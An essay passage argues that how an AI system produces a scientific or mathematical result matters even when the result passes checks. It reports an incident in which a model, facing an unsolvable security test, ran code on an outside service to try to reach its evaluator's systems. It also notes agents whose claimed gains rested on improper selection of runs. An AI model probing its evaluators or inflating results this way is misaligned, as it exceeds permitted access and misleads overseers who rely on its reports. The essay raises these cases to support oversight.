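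### If the result is correct, does the process matter?

Someone may object that none of this is necessary once a result has passed an independent check. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) gives an example from knot theory. Mathematicians suspected a link between a knot's geometry and an algebraic property called its signature. They trained a neural network to predict the signature from the geometry, and it was right about 78 percent of the time, against 25 percent by chance. By measuring which inputs most affected its predictions, they narrowed the search to three quantities and used them to formulate a conjecture. Any proof of such a conjecture has to be valid independently of the network, so nobody needs to understand the network to accept the proof.

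Duede is right about cases like this. A mathematician who only wants to use the unit distance theorem can rely on the Lean proof and ignore the 125-page summary, and would gain nothing from a hundred reruns. Duede limits the argument to results that people justify by some other means. When people treat a network's output as a finding in its own right, they need other reasons to trust it.

A correct result also leaves open where its ideas came from and who deserves credit for them. Alon and colleagues trace key ideas in the unit distance proof to earlier mathematicians. One is dividing one combination of primes by another, which Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had already done for a different purpose. Experts can recognise such a similarity by comparing the texts, and can credit the earlier work whether or not the model used it. Whether the model drew on that work is a question about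 process, and it matters for judging how original the model was.

Checking a result also doesn't show what else the system did while producing it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave a model a security test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve. AISI found that the model had run code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own evaluation systems. The attempt did no damage and leaked nothing, but it set off a security alert. If a model behaved this way while proving a theorem, a proof checker would still accept a correct proof.

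Whether a check of an experimental result is valid may depend on the process that produced the result. *Autonomous Research Agents* cites a review that documented data leakage in seventeen scientific fields. Such leakage makes a method look better than it is, and publishing the code and data does not necessarily expose it. *Beyond fabrication* reports that little of the agents' claimed improvement remained after evaluators removed the improper selection of runs. A test on data the system could not have seen would address much of this concern without relying on the system's account.

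Finally, one success does not show whether the method will work again. Daniel Litt, one of the nine mathematicians who commented on the unit distance proof, notes that the best autonomous AI mathematics has come from going through whole lists of problems and solving some of them. An overseer deciding whether to give a system more problems of the same kind would learn more from how many it tried, including those it failed to solve, than from an account of one success. For a new kind of problem, that number is a poorer guide, and it is more useful to know whether the success came from a method the system can apply again, a lucky guess or a source it happened to find.
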